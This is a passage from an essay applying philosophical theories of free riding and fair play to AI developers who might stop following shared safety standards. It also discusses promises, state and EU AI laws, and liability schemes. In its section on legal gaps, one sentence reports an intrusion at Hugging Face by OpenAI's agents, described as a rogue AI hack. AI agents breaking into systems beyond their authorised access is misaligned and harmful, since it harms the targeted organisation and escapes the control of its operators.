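The calculations so far assume that one developer's exit doesn't affect what the others do. Kagan leaves such effects out of his analysis of shopping, though he says they are often significant and may be decisive. They are especially hard to ignore among six companies that watch one another closely.

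Suppose one developer's exit has a one-in-ten chance of leading enough others to leave that the protection ends. Complying is then worth $15 million a year if losing the protection would cause more than $150 million in expected harm. This threshold is less than a quarter of the earlier one of $700 million, which counted only the chance that the others would fail for unrelated reasons.

A developer that leaves can also make the others more likely to stay. When one of the six leaves, each remaining developer's chance of being pivotal rises from 2% to 17%, which gives even selfish developers more reason to comply.

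But one developer's departure may also give the others reasons to stop complying. Managers may comply because they believe their rivals are doing their share, and stop once they see one leave. A matching clause like Anthropic's, which applies only if *all* competitors are careful, may no longer bind the others. The departing developer also has $15 million more to spend competing with the rest.

A developer that wants to leave therefore needs to know whether the others comply and why. Its exit may be fairly safe if they comply out of self-interest. But if they comply because everyone else does, its exit could bring down the standard, even one that has more participants than it needs.

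### Benefits above the threshold

The argument for release assumes that a developer's exit does no harm as long as enough others remain. Giubilini and his colleagues question this assumption for vaccination. They suppose that each unvaccinated person has a 0.1% chance of infecting someone else. One unvaccinated person in a thousand will then harm someone, even though that person's choice hardly affects the national vaccination rate. Giubilini and his colleagues argue that a smaller risk of this kind remains even with herd immunity.

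They compare two ways of giving water to thirsty people in a desert. If a thousand donors each pour a pint into a shared tank, one missing pint makes no noticeable difference to anyone. But if each donor's pint goes to a particular person, a missing pint leaves that person with nothing. A vaccination resembles both, because it slightly raises the population's immunity and may also keep a particular person from being infected.

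Their argument also depends on vaccination being cheap and safe. The most serious side effect they mention for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a bleeding disorder, occurs in about one in 40,000 vaccinated children. A developer that has to spend $15 million a year makes a much larger sacrifice than someone who gets vaccinated, so the direct benefit of its compliance has to be correspondingly larger for the argument to apply.

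The benefit is largest under standards for guarding weights and preventing misuse. A thief who can't steal one developer's model may give up, and a criminal refused by one model may not find another that helps. No developer's participation is surplus under these standards, so the direct effect of complying only adds to an already strong reason to do so.

Direct effects matter more for the standard that AI agents resist unsafe plans, which may have a real threshold. In the earlier example with 20 readers per message, more than half of all agents had to be resistant. If 80% are resistant, an accident affects fewer than two agents on average, including the first. If a developer with a fifth of the agents leaves, only 60% are resistant. That is still above the threshold, but each accident affects five agents on average. There will probably be more accidents too, because the departing developer's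 agents can adopt unsafe plans directly from users or websites.

Under a common evaluation standard, a developer whose results are no longer needed to measure an industry-wide trend might reasonably stop reporting them. But it would still have a strong reason to run the tests, because they may be the only way to find out that its model is dangerous.

In the pacing example, the developer 24 months behind the leader has the best case for being released from the pause. Its pause doesn't delay the first dangerous model, and its weaker models don't pose the kind of danger the pause is meant to prevent. It could resume work at full speed without making anyone less safe, as long as it stayed more than a year behind and its exit didn't lead the others to stop pausing.

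## Whether it is unfair to stop while others keep up the protection

Suppose the developer furthest behind in the pacing example goes back to full speed while the other five keep pausing. The public is no less safe, but the other five might object that this developer still benefits from the protection their pauses provide while no longer pausing.

The philosopher Tim Juvshik raised a similar complaint about AI companies after an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, Juvshik worries that companies that paused would give the others a free ride, because the others could get ahead and still enjoy the benefits of safer AI. Juvshik uses this to argue for regulation. A narrower question is whether a company wrongs its rivals if it stops complying once enough of them comply.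 Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of question using examples about buses, dikes and vaccines.

### The duty of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave an influential statement of the duty in 1955. According to *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979), Hart thought that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, those who obey the rules have a right to the same obedience from those who benefit. Members owe this duty to one another, so it could remain even when the public needs nothing more from them.

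John Rawls added in 1964 that the scheme must be just and benefit its members, that cooperating must require some sacrifice from each of them, and that a member must be able to enjoy the benefit without cooperating. The duty applies only to people who have accepted the benefit. Rawls also assumed that the scheme works only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates. A standard that needs only four of six developers doesn't fit that assumption, so under Rawls's version a surplus participant might be free to stop complying.

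Simmons thinks Rawls should have left this assumption out. Suppose a neighbourhood bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. Simmons thinks a resident who ignores the ban is still being unfair to the neighbours who obey it.

The philosopher M. B. E. Smith argued that breaking the rules of such a scheme is unfair only if it deprives another member of a benefit. Simmons offers the lawn as a counterexample, since watering it deprives nobody else of water. Anyone who thinks watering the lawn is unfair has a reason to doubt that "enough others comply" is a complete defence, though the example will not persuade readers who see nothing unfair in it.

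### Benefits that nobody asked for

Robert Nozick rejected the whole principle in 1974. He imagined a neighbourhood where 364 other adults set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. After 138 days your turn comes. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, but Nozick thinks you may refuse, because you never agreed to take part and would rather have no entertainment than give up a day. He argues that if merely benefiting created a debt, people could throw books into your house and then bill you for them.

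A developer might say the same about a standard that its rivals designed. But the loudspeakers are an easy case for Nozick because the benefit is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a harder one, in which tigers threaten a village and the residents propose to collect wood for a fence. The fence is worth far more to each villager than the work, and nobody can build it to protect only those who helped. Refusing to collect wood seems unfair even if a villager never asked for a fence. A standard that prevents an industry-wide disaster is much more like the fence than the loudspeakers.

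Simmons answers Nozick differently, by distinguishing people who accept a benefit from people who merely receive it. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you cleverer, you have received a benefit but not accepted it. To accept a benefit, you must have wanted it or tried to get it, or at least not have tried to avoid it. By this distinction, Nozick's neighbour is a bystander who merely receives the benefits of a scheme other people have built around him.

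Under this distinction, a developer that never joined a standard and always said it was pointless has some claim to be a bystander, but one that helped write the standard and welcomed its rivals' compliance for several years does not. The second developer may also have promised to comply, which would be a separate reason to continue.

### Cullity's three conditions

In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) tries to work out when it is unfair to refuse to pay for a benefit, including one you didn't ask for. In one case, a town runs its buses on an honour system and a passenger rides without buying a ticket, which harms nobody but is plainly unfair. In the other, elves repair shoes that a householder left outside overnight, then send a bill. The householder may fairly refuse to pay, even though the work is worth the price.

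According to Cullity, someone who benefits from a scheme and doesn't do what it requires is being unfair if:

1. they are better off with the scheme, even after doing their part, than they would be without it;
2. treating all similar demands as binding would not make practically everyone worse off;
3. they are not refusing as a way of raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The bus fare meets all three conditions, but the elves' demand fails the second. If people had to pay for every unrequested service worth its price, the resulting commercial system would be so inefficient that it would impoverish them.

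Cullity thinks the passenger is unfair because she makes a special case of herself. The bus exists only because other people are willing to pay, and she relies on their willingness without sharing it. This would be true even if she had never asked for the bus, so Cullity thinks the principle also covers a fisherman on a polluted lake. All the other fishermen agree to stop polluting and to help clean it up, but he carries on as before and says he never asked for their help. His pollution alone may be too slight to affect the fish, which would make his participation surplus, but Cullity still judges him unfair.

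Cullity has individuals in mind, but the conditions are easy to apply to the six developers whose standard needs four of them to comply. Each developer gains $60 million a year from the protection and pays $15 million, so each is $45 million better off, which meets the first condition. The second condition probably holds if "similar demands" means the demands of other schemes against disasters that threaten everyone. It would fail if companies had to pay for any campaign that a rival thought good for the industry.

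The third condition is more complicated. A standard can be objectionable, for example if the largest companies wrote it to keep small ones out of the market. But a company can use that objection as a defense only if it is the reason the company stopped complying. A company that leaves to save $15 million can't defend itself by pointing to the standard's flaws.

One of the flaws Cullity mentions is waste, and a standard that requires six companies to do the work of four may well be wasteful. Simmons's view of the watering ban suggests that a member must obey anyway. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a member can keep complying while it tells the others that the standard is too demanding and proposes easier terms for all of them.

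### Why vaccination may be an exception

The case against the surplus participant looks fairly strong so far. Verweij (2022) accepts most of it in *The (Un)fairness of Vaccination Freeriding* but denies that people who refuse vaccines treat the vaccinated unfairly.

Verweij agrees that most parents who refuse the measles vaccine are free riding. They consider the risk of measles too small to justify a vaccine, but it is small only because other people are vaccinated. An exception is parents who think measles is good for a child's development, some of whom hold parties to spread it. They aren't free riding, because they don't want the protection.

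People mostly get vaccinated to protect themselves or their children, and that protection is worth much more to them than avoiding a sore arm and a trip to the doctor. They would have it even if few others were vaccinated. When enough people make this choice, herd immunity follows without anyone having to do more. Verweij says that herd immunity "supervenes" on private benefits, meaning that it arises from protection each person already had a reason to want. A vaccinated person who complains about free riders therefore has no burden to call unfair, because she did nothing for them that she wasn't already doing for herself.

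A dike is different because the builders' effort does nothing for them unless others join in. If the residents finish only 90% of it, the river floods everyone. When the dike holds and a neighbour who never helped stays dry behind it, the builders have carried a burden that he avoided. Verweij says something similar about fishermen who stop polluting a lake. A partial effort makes the water somewhat cleaner, but what each fisherman gains from his sacrifice still depends on the others.

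The argument does not cover every vaccine. Some programmes vaccinate one group mainly to protect another, as in proposals to give schoolchildren the flu vaccine for the sake of the elderly. The children may not gain enough to outweigh the burden. Verweij adds that children who opt out aren't clearly free riding, since they get little from the group's protection.

Verweij does not conclude that refusing a vaccine is acceptable. Refusal can weaken herd immunity and put other people at risk, and it shows a lack of solidarity with those who can't be vaccinated. Free riders also use up some of the limited protection herd immunity offers, which the most vulnerable need. These objections are serious, but they concern what people owe to the vulnerable and don't give the vaccinated a separate complaint.

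### Kelsall's replies

Kelsall (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding*, gives four replies. The first is that many people had little to fear from COVID-19 themselves. Young adults often got vaccinated mainly to protect others through herd immunity, with their own immunity as a side benefit.

The second concerns people for whom vaccines are unsafe or ineffective. They can't protect themselves with a vaccine, but they can keep their distance from others and test themselves regularly. Kelsall thinks those who do this have done their fair share, so they can complain about healthy people who refuse the vaccine. Healthy people can't answer that complaint by keeping their distance too, because that would be like paying half the bus fare when they can afford all of it.

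Kelsall's third reply is that taking a benefit can be unfair even if it puts no extra burden on the contributors. In Kelsall's example, John's neighbours pay to repair their private road, and John refuses to pay his share, though he could easily afford it. The neighbours tell the workmen to skip his stretch, but the workmen kindly repair it anyway at no extra charge. Kelsall says John is still free riding, because his stretch would have stayed broken if the neighbours had not paid for the rest.

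The fourth is that refusing a vaccine can prolong an outbreak and leave everyone else needing more boosters. Kelsall accepts that this may not apply to COVID-19, which mutates too quickly for vaccination to eliminate it, but it could apply to other diseases.

The first and fourth replies identify real burdens, so Verweij's reasoning would allow a complaint in those cases. The road example is less convincing. If each neighbour would have paid to repair their own stretch whatever the others did, Verweij could say that John's smooth stretch is just luck. If the repairs were worthwhile only because the neighbours shared the cost, the road example is no different from the dike example.

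Verweij's argument has a weakness when there are surplus participants. Bauch and Earn showed that for the last people to be vaccinated, the vaccine's risks can exceed the remaining risk from the disease, so these people might carry a small net burden after all. The burden is smaller if herd immunity doesn't last, because their own immunity will then protect them.

### Taxes in a year of surplus

Verweij also says that defenders of a duty to vaccinate would like to compare it to the duty to pay taxes. Citizens must pay taxes even when the government has a budget surplus. The government may not need any particular person's money, but fairness still requires everyone to share the burden.

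Giubilini (2019), in *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination*, compares vaccination to paying taxes. One person's taxes make almost no difference to what a government can do, but he argues that people still owe them because the cost to each is modest, the community has a collective duty to maintain important public goods, and fairness requires its members to share the work. He thinks the same reasons apply to vaccination, even in a country that already has herd immunity.

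If Verweij is right that vaccination is no real burden, the comparison with taxes fails for most vaccines, because taxes are a burden. But it would then apply even more strongly to AI standards that cost companies money.

Giubilini limits the argument in two ways that matter more for AI than for measles. Contributing is a duty only if the burden is small; otherwise it is generous. A cost of $15 million a year is small for a company that earns billions, but it could ruin a start-up. The duty also weakens if too many others fail to do their part. A company may therefore owe its rivals little in fairness when hardly any of them comply, even if the public badly needs it to comply.

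Giubilini also admits that his case is weaker when the threshold for herd immunity is low. With measles, about 95% of people must be vaccinated, so a rule for everyone exposes only another two or three percent to the vaccine's small risks. If a safety standard needs only four of six developers to work, up to a third of them might be complying without adding any protection. Some of those extra developers are needed as a safety margin, but the more there are beyond that margin, the weaker the case for requiring every company to keep complying.

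Citizens don't have to accept a permanent surplus. They can ask the government to lower taxes, but they may not reduce their own tax bill while everyone else's stays the same.

### Security for oneself and restraint for others

Verweij and Kelsall disagree about vaccines, and applying their dispute to AI companies goes beyond what either argues. But Verweij's reasoning suggests asking whether complying would be worth its cost to the company if no other company complied. The table applies this test to three measures, with invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

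| Measure | Cost to the company | Benefit to it if it acts alone | Burden left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for very valuable trade secrets | 40 | 45 | None |
| Security in the earlier example | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Delaying a new model | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Guarding model weights is like vaccination in that it protects whoever does it. A company that guards its weights because they are worth stealing isn't making a sacrifice for its rivals, so it can't complain of unfairness if one of them is careless. The careless company may still be acting wrongly, because it makes the public less safe. Fairness would settle whether it is acting wrongly only if a theft could no longer hurt the public, perhaps because anyone could already download an equally capable model. In that case, the careful companies would be guarding only their own secrets, and the careless one would owe them nothing.

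Delaying a model is like building the dike. A company that pauses gives up sales every month and gets almost nothing in return unless its closest rivals pause too. In the pacing example, the leader gained only one month by pausing alone. If a company stops while still enjoying the safety that the others' pauses provide, it avoids a burden they have carried, and Verweij's argument does not justify this.

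The middle row is probably the most common case. Security that is partly worthwhile for its own sake leaves a burden of $15 million, which compliant companies can complain about carrying alone. A security programme can also become less worthwhile to the company as it gets stricter. Basic protection against criminals may pay for itself, but protection against a foreign intelligence service may cost far more than the company's secrets are worth to it, so the extra spending mostly benefits the public. Kelsall's first reply fits that extra spending well because the company, like the young people who got vaccinated to protect others, isn't spending the money mainly for itself.

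Fairness therefore demands most where compliance is most expensive, which is also where companies will most want to leave.

Another defence that some philosophers give of vaccine refusers is unlikely to help a company. Kelsall reports that Ethan Bradley and Mark Navin argue that most refusers aren't free riders because they don't see themselves as using anyone else's protection. Kelsall replies that a tourist who doesn't know she has to buy a bus ticket still owes the fare. Whoever is right, a company that leaves because enough others comply knows that it is relying on them. It is closer to the American vaccine critic Robert Sears, quoted by Verweij, who advised parents who feared the measles vaccine not to share their fears with their neighbours, because the disease would probably increase if too many people avoided it.

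### When the free rider is a competitor

AI companies compete for customers and staff, so a company that stops following a shared safety standard can put those that still follow it at a disadvantage. By contrast, a family that refuses a vaccine hardly leaves its vaccinated neighbors worse off, as long as herd immunity holds.

In the pacing example, the fifth developer starts 14 months behind the leader, and the public is just as safe whether or not that developer pauses. But if the four companies ahead of it pause for a year and it doesn't, it reaches the same level of capability only two months after the leader. The leader has then lost twelve months of its advantage by doing what the standard required.

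The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this "foul dealing". Kelsall explains it as benefiting from a scheme without contributing, in a way that leaves a contributor worse off. Kelsall applies the idea to people who can't be vaccinated, but it fits commercial rivals at least as well, because a free-riding company may take its gains directly from the companies whose restraint protects it.

Compliers can also lose money in a simpler way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people share the cost of a public good, each free rider raises the average bill for the rest. If six developers share a testing centre that costs $60 million a year, each pays $10 million. If one leaves, the other five pay $12 million each, even if the centre protects the public just as well without the sixth company's results.

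A company that leaves the standard gains an advantage that lasts only while most of the others decline to take it. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has arrogated to itself "a privilege that you rely on others' not taking". The six developers can't all save money this way, because the protection fails as soon as three have left. In ordinary competition, by contrast, a developer that finds a cheaper way to train models may ruin a rival without wronging it. Nobody has a right to keep their market share, and the rival is free to look for a cheaper method too, which both could use at once.

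A company gains this competitive advantage by avoiding a burden, so the advantage is greatest in cases that resemble the dike. A company that drops security measures that are worth more to it than they cost hurts itself and gains no advantage over its rivals.

Even if leaving is unfair, it doesn't follow that the others may force the company to stay. Cullity thinks fishermen who used force against the one who pollutes would be claiming a power that they rely on everyone else to leave to the police. Daniel McDermott goes further and holds, according to Parsons's *Fair‐Play Obligations* (2005), that free riding may be morally wrong even though the community has no right to demand a contribution. If McDermott is right, the remaining developers could justly criticise the one that left and perhaps refuse to work with it, but they couldn't claim that it owed them compliance.

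### Small companies and shareholders

So far, the six developers have all paid the same amount and gained the same amount. In a real industry, some companies would gain much less than others from preventing a disaster, but a thorough security or testing programme might not cost them proportionally less.

Suppose five large developers each gain $70 million a year from a standard and a small one gains $10 million, while complying costs each developer $15 million. The small developer would be better off with neither the cost nor the protection, so Cullity's first condition fails. Cullity describes a similar case, in which a town decides to keep its pavements immaculate and sends everyone a large bill, including a poor resident. The price is reasonable for the work, but the resident can fairly say that clean pavements aren't worth that much to him.

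Simmons suggests that people should share burdens in proportion to their benefits. The six companies together gain $360 million and spend $90 million, so each should pay a quarter of what it gains. That is $2.5 million for the small company and $17.5 million for each large one. The small company can't reduce its spending to that share by securing only a sixth of its model weights, but the large companies could each contribute $2.5 million towards the small company's costs.

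If the small company's model is dangerous, the public may need the company to comply fully, whoever pays. Its complaint would then justify helping it with the cost, but not leaving the model unguarded. If it really can't comply fully, it can still help in another way, as people who can't be vaccinated do by keeping their distance. For example, it might limit its most capable model to a few vetted customers. A rich company that chose this cheaper option would be contributing less than its fair share.

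Managers' duty to shareholders can't settle whether leaving the standard is fair. Managers can also argue that the money they would spend on complying belongs to the shareholders, which is a reason to avoid waste. But it doesn't justify treating other people unfairly, just as an accountant's duty to a client doesn't justify helping the client evade taxes. Shareholders' interests are a good reason to leave if leaving is safe and fair to the companies that stay.

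Shareholders' interests may also differ from what managers assume. An investor with shares in all six developers gains nothing when one of them takes customers from another, but could lose a great deal if the protection collapses.

### Fair ways to share the slack

A standard's slack is the compliance it could do without while keeping a safety margin. Making everyone comply forever is one fair way to deal with slack, but there are others.

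In *Free Riders Play Fair*, Takikawa (2012) imagines three people in a boat that needs only two rowers. If all three row, each gets a benefit of 3. If two row, each rower gets 2 and the passenger gets 6. A third rower therefore lowers the group's total from 10 to 9. If the three take turns resting, each averages 3⅓, which is better for everyone than always rowing together.

Takikawa argues that a passenger chosen to rest by a fair procedure, such as rotation or a lottery, does the rowers no injustice. An army that chooses conscripts by lot can be as fair as one that calls up everybody. Takikawa concludes from this that free riders are never unfair, and that when they do wrong, it is by breaking a rule without a good excuse. But the example shows only that resting can be fair when the group has a fair way of choosing who rests. A passenger who simply put down her oars would be taking the rest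 that such a procedure might have given her, even though none took place.

Takikawa would also sometimes allow a person to keep free riding because they were the first to do so. This would be a bad rule for AI companies because it would reward whichever developer left the standard earliest. Managers who expected others to leave would hurry to leave before them, and too many might leave for the standard to keep providing protection.

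How much slack there is depends on the margin. With six developers and a threshold of four, there may be none, since all six were needed to keep the yearly chance of failure below 1%. Now suppose that twelve developers comply with a standard that needs four. Six are enough to provide the same margin, so the other six could rest. There are several ways to arrange this:

- **Lighter terms for everyone.** Each of the twelve could do half as much. This suits work that companies can divide, such as reporting results to measure an industry-wide trend. It doesn't suit security, because a half-guarded model is easy to steal.
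- **Taking turns.** Each company could comply every other year, which would cut its average cost from $15 million a year to $7.5 million if stopping and restarting were free. This works badly for pauses in development. The companies that rested first would gain a lead, and might keep it when their turn came to pause.
- **A lottery with compensation.** Six companies chosen by lot could comply, and each of the others could pay one of them $7.5 million a year. Every company would then bear the same cost.
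- **Exemptions by need.** The companies that find compliance hardest could rest, as long as their models aren't the ones that most need safeguards.

Giubilini considers a lottery that would excuse perhaps 2% of the population from vaccination. He would accept it only if people were also willing to excuse a few taxpayers from paying taxes by lottery, and he suspects they wouldn't be. A dozen AI companies could more easily agree to such a lottery than millions of taxpayers, because they can watch the draw and those that aren't excused can be compensated.

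He also warns that letting people pay a tax instead of getting vaccinated might leave too few people willing to be vaccinated. The developers would face the same problem if any of them could pay for an exemption, so they would have to set the number of exemptions before selling or allotting them.

An exemption based on need can also be unfair if it gives the exempt developer a commercial windfall. Excusing the fifth developer in the pacing example would let it gain twelve months on the leader. It would be fairer if that developer paid part of its gains to the companies that pause, or waited some time before releasing its finished model.

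All of these arrangements need the other members' agreement, or at least a procedure they have accepted. A company that stops on its own takes a share of the slack that the others could have used. Until the members change the terms, it is like Simmons's resident under the watering ban, and fairness gives it a reason to keep complying while it argues for a better rule. But if the others refuse for years to consider any way of sharing the slack, they are insisting on a sacrifice that does nobody any good, and Cullity's third condition would allow the company to leave in open protest against the waste.

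## Promises, laws and the conditions for stopping

A developer that could otherwise fairly leave a wasteful standard may have promised to stay. Suppose you promise a friend a lift home from a party, and later two other guests offer to drive the same friend. Your friend will now get home whatever you do. Your friend will probably release you from the promise if you ask, but it would be wrong to drive away without asking, even though a guest who never offered a lift could leave at any time.

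A developer that has publicly committed to a standard is like the driver, and one that never joined is like the other guest. The one that never joined may still have duties, because its models are dangerous or because the law applies to it, but it hasn't told anyone they can count on it to follow the standard.

### Giving assurance

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promising as a way of giving people assurance. Suppose you know that someone wants to be sure you will do something, you deliberately lead them to expect it, and you both understand this. You must then do it unless they release you or you have some special justification. This holds even if they haven't changed their plans because of what you said, since the duty comes from the assurance you gave them.

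Scanlon also describes a weaker duty. If you have led people to rely on you without promising anything, you must take reasonable steps to protect them from significant loss. A timely warning may be enough. A developer that followed a standard for years without committing to it might owe its rivals a warning before it stopped, but one that made a promise to them must keep it.

AI companies publish safety commitments largely to give the kind of assurance Scanlon described, and several groups may have relied on it. Other signatories may have accepted the burdens of a standard because they expected everyone to share them. An engineer may have turned down a job elsewhere because of a company's promises. Anthropic gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it presumably expects them to take the policy seriously. A hospital that chose a supplier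 for its safety record can switch if it gets enough warning, but the engineer can't get back the years spent at the company.

Governments have relied on these promises too. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and the law requires large developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. If the companies' promises helped persuade legislators to choose this approach over stricter rules, a company that drops its promises still benefits from the lighter law that those promises helped it get.

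Only the people who received a promise can release a developer from it. Other signatories can release the developer from what it owes them, but not from what it promised the public. A developer can't ask everyone in the world to release it, so a government is probably the closest thing to a representative of the public. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, so they would be the natural ones to approach.

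A company that reserves the right to change its policy, as Anthropic does, has still promised to follow the policy until it changes it. Similarly, a shop that can change its opening hours should still open today at the time posted on its door. The right to change may also be limited to certain reasons. In the Seoul commitments, it covers developments in the science, such as evidence that a test doesn't work. The discovery that rivals are being careful is not obviously such a development, so a signatory that left for that reason would be interpreting the text too loosely.

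How a company presents its policy also matters. If its executives call the policy a binding commitment in speeches, and only an appendix mentions that it can change, people may reasonably expect the policy to be more binding than the appendix says. Scanlon thinks we must take care not to create false expectations that will harm people who rely on them. Both sides of the dispute over Anthropic's 2026 revision could accept this principle and still disagree about what people had reason to expect.

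If companies are held to their promises, there is a real risk that they will stop making them, since a company that promises nothing isn't bound. Treating promises as empty would not help, because nobody would gain any assurance from them. Companies can instead make narrower promises, with an end date or with conditions that everyone can read in advance.

### What the law requires

A legal duty applies whether or not a company has promised anything. The table compares California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act as rewritten by a bill in the New York State Assembly (2026), and the EU's rules.

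| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at accredited universities is exempt | Providers of general-purpose models; the safety duties cover models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable |
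| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Assess and reduce systemic risks; code signatories also keep a safety framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
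| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The code of practice is a voluntary way of meeting the AI Act's requirements. A company that leaves the code must still meet them and show in some other way that it does. The code also requires signatories to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). That should make safeguards less likely to lapse without anyone deciding to drop them.

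None of these duties depends on how many other developers comply. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable for a penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and showing that its rivals were following theirs would not be a defence.

The two state laws also rule out one version of the argument from marginal risk. Their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A rival's unguarded chatbot therefore doesn't count as an existing source, though it might under Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

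Competitors can still affect what the law requires of a company, because each company writes its own framework. A company could include an escape clause and use it without violating the framework. It could also rewrite the framework, though both states require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The justification could be that enough others comply, since neither law sets a standard for it. Ziosi and colleagues discuss how detailed the frameworks must be, among other questions for California's regulators.

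A company's best-known promises may not be in its legal framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so breaking it would probably not, by itself, violate the separate framework that the company uses for SB 53. A false statement about following the voluntary policy might still be illegal, because both states ban materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

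The penalties may also be too small to change a selfish company's decision. In the example where four of six developers must comply, compliance costs $15 million a year, but is worth only $1.3 million to a developer that thinks each rival is 95% likely to comply. With a fine, the developer gains from complying if:

benefit × chance of being pivotal + fine × chance of being caught > cost

If it has an even chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $27.4 million. That would take 28 violations in California or ten in New York. However, an attorney general might count one long lapse as several violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine. Amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, which is easily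 enough.

The laws also have gaps in coverage. A start-up with a dangerous model and less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to write a framework in either state. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need another law. SB 53 also didn't cover the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The statute makes loss of control of a model a reportable incident in its own right only if it kills or injures someone.

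Enforcement is just beginning. The European Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers must register by 1 January (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

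A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If it passed, companies would still have whatever duties their promises create, which is one reason those promises matter even where a law exists.

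### Making rivals share the damages

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. Friedman takes the idea from American state associations that use other insurers' money to pay the customers of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

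Suppose a small developer has $5 billion in assets, and leaving a standard would raise the yearly chance of a $65 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The developer can't lose more than its assets, so its expected losses would rise by $5 million a year (0.1% of $5 billion). Victims would bear the other $60 billion of damage if the disaster happened. Leaving would save the developer $15 million, so ordinary liability isn't enough to keep it in the standard.

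Under Friedman's scheme, that $60 billion would fall on the other five developers, so the small developer's exit would raise their combined expected costs by $60 million a year. They would save money by paying the whole $15 million cost of its compliance. They could also demand audits, or set up a joint insurance fund that gives better cover to members with stronger safeguards.

The pressure from rivals would depend on how dangerous an exit was. If the departing developer was surplus, the others' expected costs would hardly change, so they would have little financial reason to object, though they might still think the exit unfair.

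Companies might take more risks if their rivals have to pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. Friedman also points out that companies already have an incentive to take risks, because victims bear whatever a bankrupt company can't pay. Moving that cost to rivals at least puts it on companies that can watch and pressure the one taking the risks.

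A bigger problem is how to set the shares. A company that drops its safeguards still has the same computing power and revenue, so a formula based on those measures would not raise its share. To do that, the formula would have to include audit results. The scheme also works only if courts find the first company liable, as Friedman acknowledges. And some disasters could cost more than the whole industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

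*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* instead favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the few major developers it covers, for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The developers would still share one another's losses, but the insurer could raise a developer's premium as soon as that developer weakened its safeguards. Such an insurer is unlikely to form unless governments require the cover. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

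### Leaving alone and leaving by agreement

A developer that decides by itself whether to leave a standard has a conflict of interest, because it estimates how much the others need its participation and keeps the $15 million if it decides that they don't. An agreed release gives a say to people who would suffer if that estimate were wrong. The agreement can also settle which of several interchangeable developers may leave.

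The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have called for an arrangement that could include such terms. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they ask the laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties can verify, without treating it as a substitute for government action. They want the laboratories to cooperate until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for more capable systems. Because this condition depends on the danger, a company could not justify stopping just by counting how many others had joined.

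If a developer leaves alone, it should give enough notice for another to replace its contribution. Suppose five developers comply with a standard that needs four, and a newcomer is willing to replace one that leaves but needs nine months to prepare. With nine months' notice, five developers comply throughout. If the departing developer instead stops at once and announces it 30 days later, as the state laws allow when a company rewrites its framework, only four comply for about ten months. If each complying developer has a 95% chance of success in a given year, as assumed earlier, the yearly chance that the protection fails is about 16 percentage points higher with four than with five.

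Replacement safeguards can make a shorter notice period acceptable. A developer that stops reporting test results used to track an industry-wide trend could keep running the tests and promise to publish any alarming result. One that can no longer afford the best security could delete its most dangerous model, or let only a few vetted customers use it while other developers adjust. A safeguard is a replacement only if it protects against the same danger, so better labelling of AI-generated images can't replace protection against the theft of model weights.

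### Five reasons for stopping

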